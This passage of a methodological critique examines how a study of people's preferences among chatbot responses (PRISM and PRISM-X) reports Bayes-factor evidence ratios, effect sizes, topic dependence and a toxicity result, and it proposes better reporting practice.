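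Other omitted causes, such as accuracy, are harder to measure. An accurate answer may also be better reasoned, and people may prefer it for its accuracy. Random intercepts for the language models remove only differences in average quality between models, so accuracy can still raise the coefficient for reasoning if the same model answers some questions more accurately than others.

### Other people, prompts and models

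The evidence ratio describes uncertainty only for the kind of data in the study. The sample leaned toward white and Western people. The participants also had less experience with chatbots than people have now. Among the 530 who returned for PRISM-X, daily use rose from 5.3 percent in 2023 to 32.3 percent in 2025. But 92 percent of them agreed that the preferences they had described two years earlier still applied, so the older data are not necessarily obsolete.

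The results also depend on what people talk about. The coefficient for reasoning and nuance in analysis 1a was 1.453 in controversial conversations and 0.766 in unguided ones. The difference is about 3.1 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. The overall coefficient of 1.036 partly reflects how many conversations of each type the organisers chose to collect. The preference for reasoning could be weaker for a chatbot that mostly gets requests for recipes or help with code.

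*Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) found similar differences between topics in an experiment with comments below two news articles. Putting curious comments first made the discussion seem more respectful, trustworthy and interesting below the article about politics, but not below the one about dining.

The way researchers ask for a preference can also change the result. When PRISM-X participants both rated and ranked four models after the same conversations, the model they rated highest was the one they ranked first in only 68.8 percent of cases. The calculation with random slopes showed that the smaller effects might not hold for other language models.

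### Effect size and sample size

With enough data, the evidence for any nonzero difference will pass any fixed threshold. Suppose one model refuses 10 percent of requests and another refuses 10.5 percent. If the observed rates match these and the responses are independent, reaching an evidence ratio of 100 takes about 40,000 responses per model. Reaching a BF10 of 100 against the point null, with a Normal(0, 1) prior on the log-odds, takes about 130,000. An automated test can collect that many responses, but few users would notice a difference of half a percentage point.

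Ward and colleagues detected some biases related to gender and institutional affiliation in their large dataset of ratings, but each explained less than 1 percent of the variance.

Analysis 3 of the PRISM preference study has an even clearer example. Curiosity in the user's message predicts toxicity in the reply with an evidence ratio of 11,999, but the coefficient is only 0.007. The reply to a message that certainly shows curiosity would score 0.007 higher on toxicity than the reply to a message that certainly does not. If the outcome was the logarithm of toxicity, toxicity would be 0.7 percent higher. Either effect is too small to matter, yet the result has the same asterisk as the strong preference for reasoning.

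The size of a coefficient can also mislead, because it describes the effect of changing an attribute from 0 to 1, a change that may hardly ever occur. Within one linear regression, a coefficient's distance from zero in standard errors is roughly proportional to the effect of a typical difference in the attribute. In analysis 1b, the coefficient for toxicity is more than half as large as the one for reasoning and nuance. But the toxicity coefficient is 5.4 standard errors from zero and the other is 29, so a typical difference in toxicity has only about a fifth of the effect.

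### What the threshold gets right

The cut-off of 100 is stricter than the usual requirement of p below 0.05, which corresponds to an evidence ratio of 39. The difference had little effect here, because only two of the study's 134 results lie between 39 and 100, but a strict threshold still protects against the most marginal claims. The team also published its estimates, standard errors, data and code, which readers need to check these points.

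The evidence for the preference for reasoning and nuance is much stronger. Its coefficient in analysis 1a is 11.5 standard errors from zero, too far for any reasonable prior to change the conclusion. Even if overcounting responses had halved the standard error, the coefficient would still be 5.8 standard errors from zero. It is also positive in all eight regressions in analyses 1a and 1b.

An omitted cause would have to be very strong to explain this result. To lower the evidence ratio to 100, it would need to account for 0.83 of the coefficient of 1.036. If the omitted cause were length, with the effect from PRISM-X, responses that scored one unit higher would have to be about 180 characters longer, which is more than half the length of a 50-word answer. People in this study very probably preferred answers that the classifier rated as well reasoned and nuanced, but it is less certain that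 they preferred them because of the reasoning.

### Reporting the toxicity result

Psychologists have used Bayes factors for longer, and they also misreport them. Tendeiro, Kiers and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosing the Misuse of the Bayes Factor in Applied Research*, reviewed 167 articles and found signs of misconceptions, as others had for p-values. In the PRISM preference study, the main problem is the label "BF", which does not specify which hypotheses are being compared.

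The paper's sentence on toxicity gives the coefficient, an interval, the "BF" and a 10.73 percent increase in the odds. A better version would be:

> Responses with a toxicity score 0.1 higher had 7.6 percent higher odds of getting the highest score in their conversation (95 percent credible interval 1.7 to 13.7 percent; posterior probability of a positive association 99.3 percent), but their scores were 6.4 percent lower on average (4.1 to 8.6 percent). We do not know why the two results differ, and neither analysis adjusts for response length or refusals.

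The sentence doesn't use the word "significant" or state that people like toxic answers. It still relies on a regression that treats competing responses as independent, so the percentages for the highest score could change under a conditional logit.

A study that uses a threshold should report several other things beside it, either in the text or in a table:

| What to report | For toxicity and the highest score |
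|---|---|
| The hypotheses compared | a positive against a negative association |
| Posterior draws on each side | 3,972 positive, 28 negative |
| BF10 against zero for several priors | 5.9, 5.7 and 2.9 for standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2.5 |
| The effect as a probability | a 25 percent chance of winning becomes 26.4 percent for a 0.1 increase |
| Number of tests and choice of direction | 134 one-sided tests; the directions seem to follow the estimates |
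| Check of the judge against people | none reported for these responses |
| Results of other reasonable analyses | opposite sign for the logarithm of the score |

If there is room for only one of these, researchers should give the estimate with its standard error. Readers can then calculate an approximate evidence ratio, and a Bayes factor for whatever prior they find plausible.
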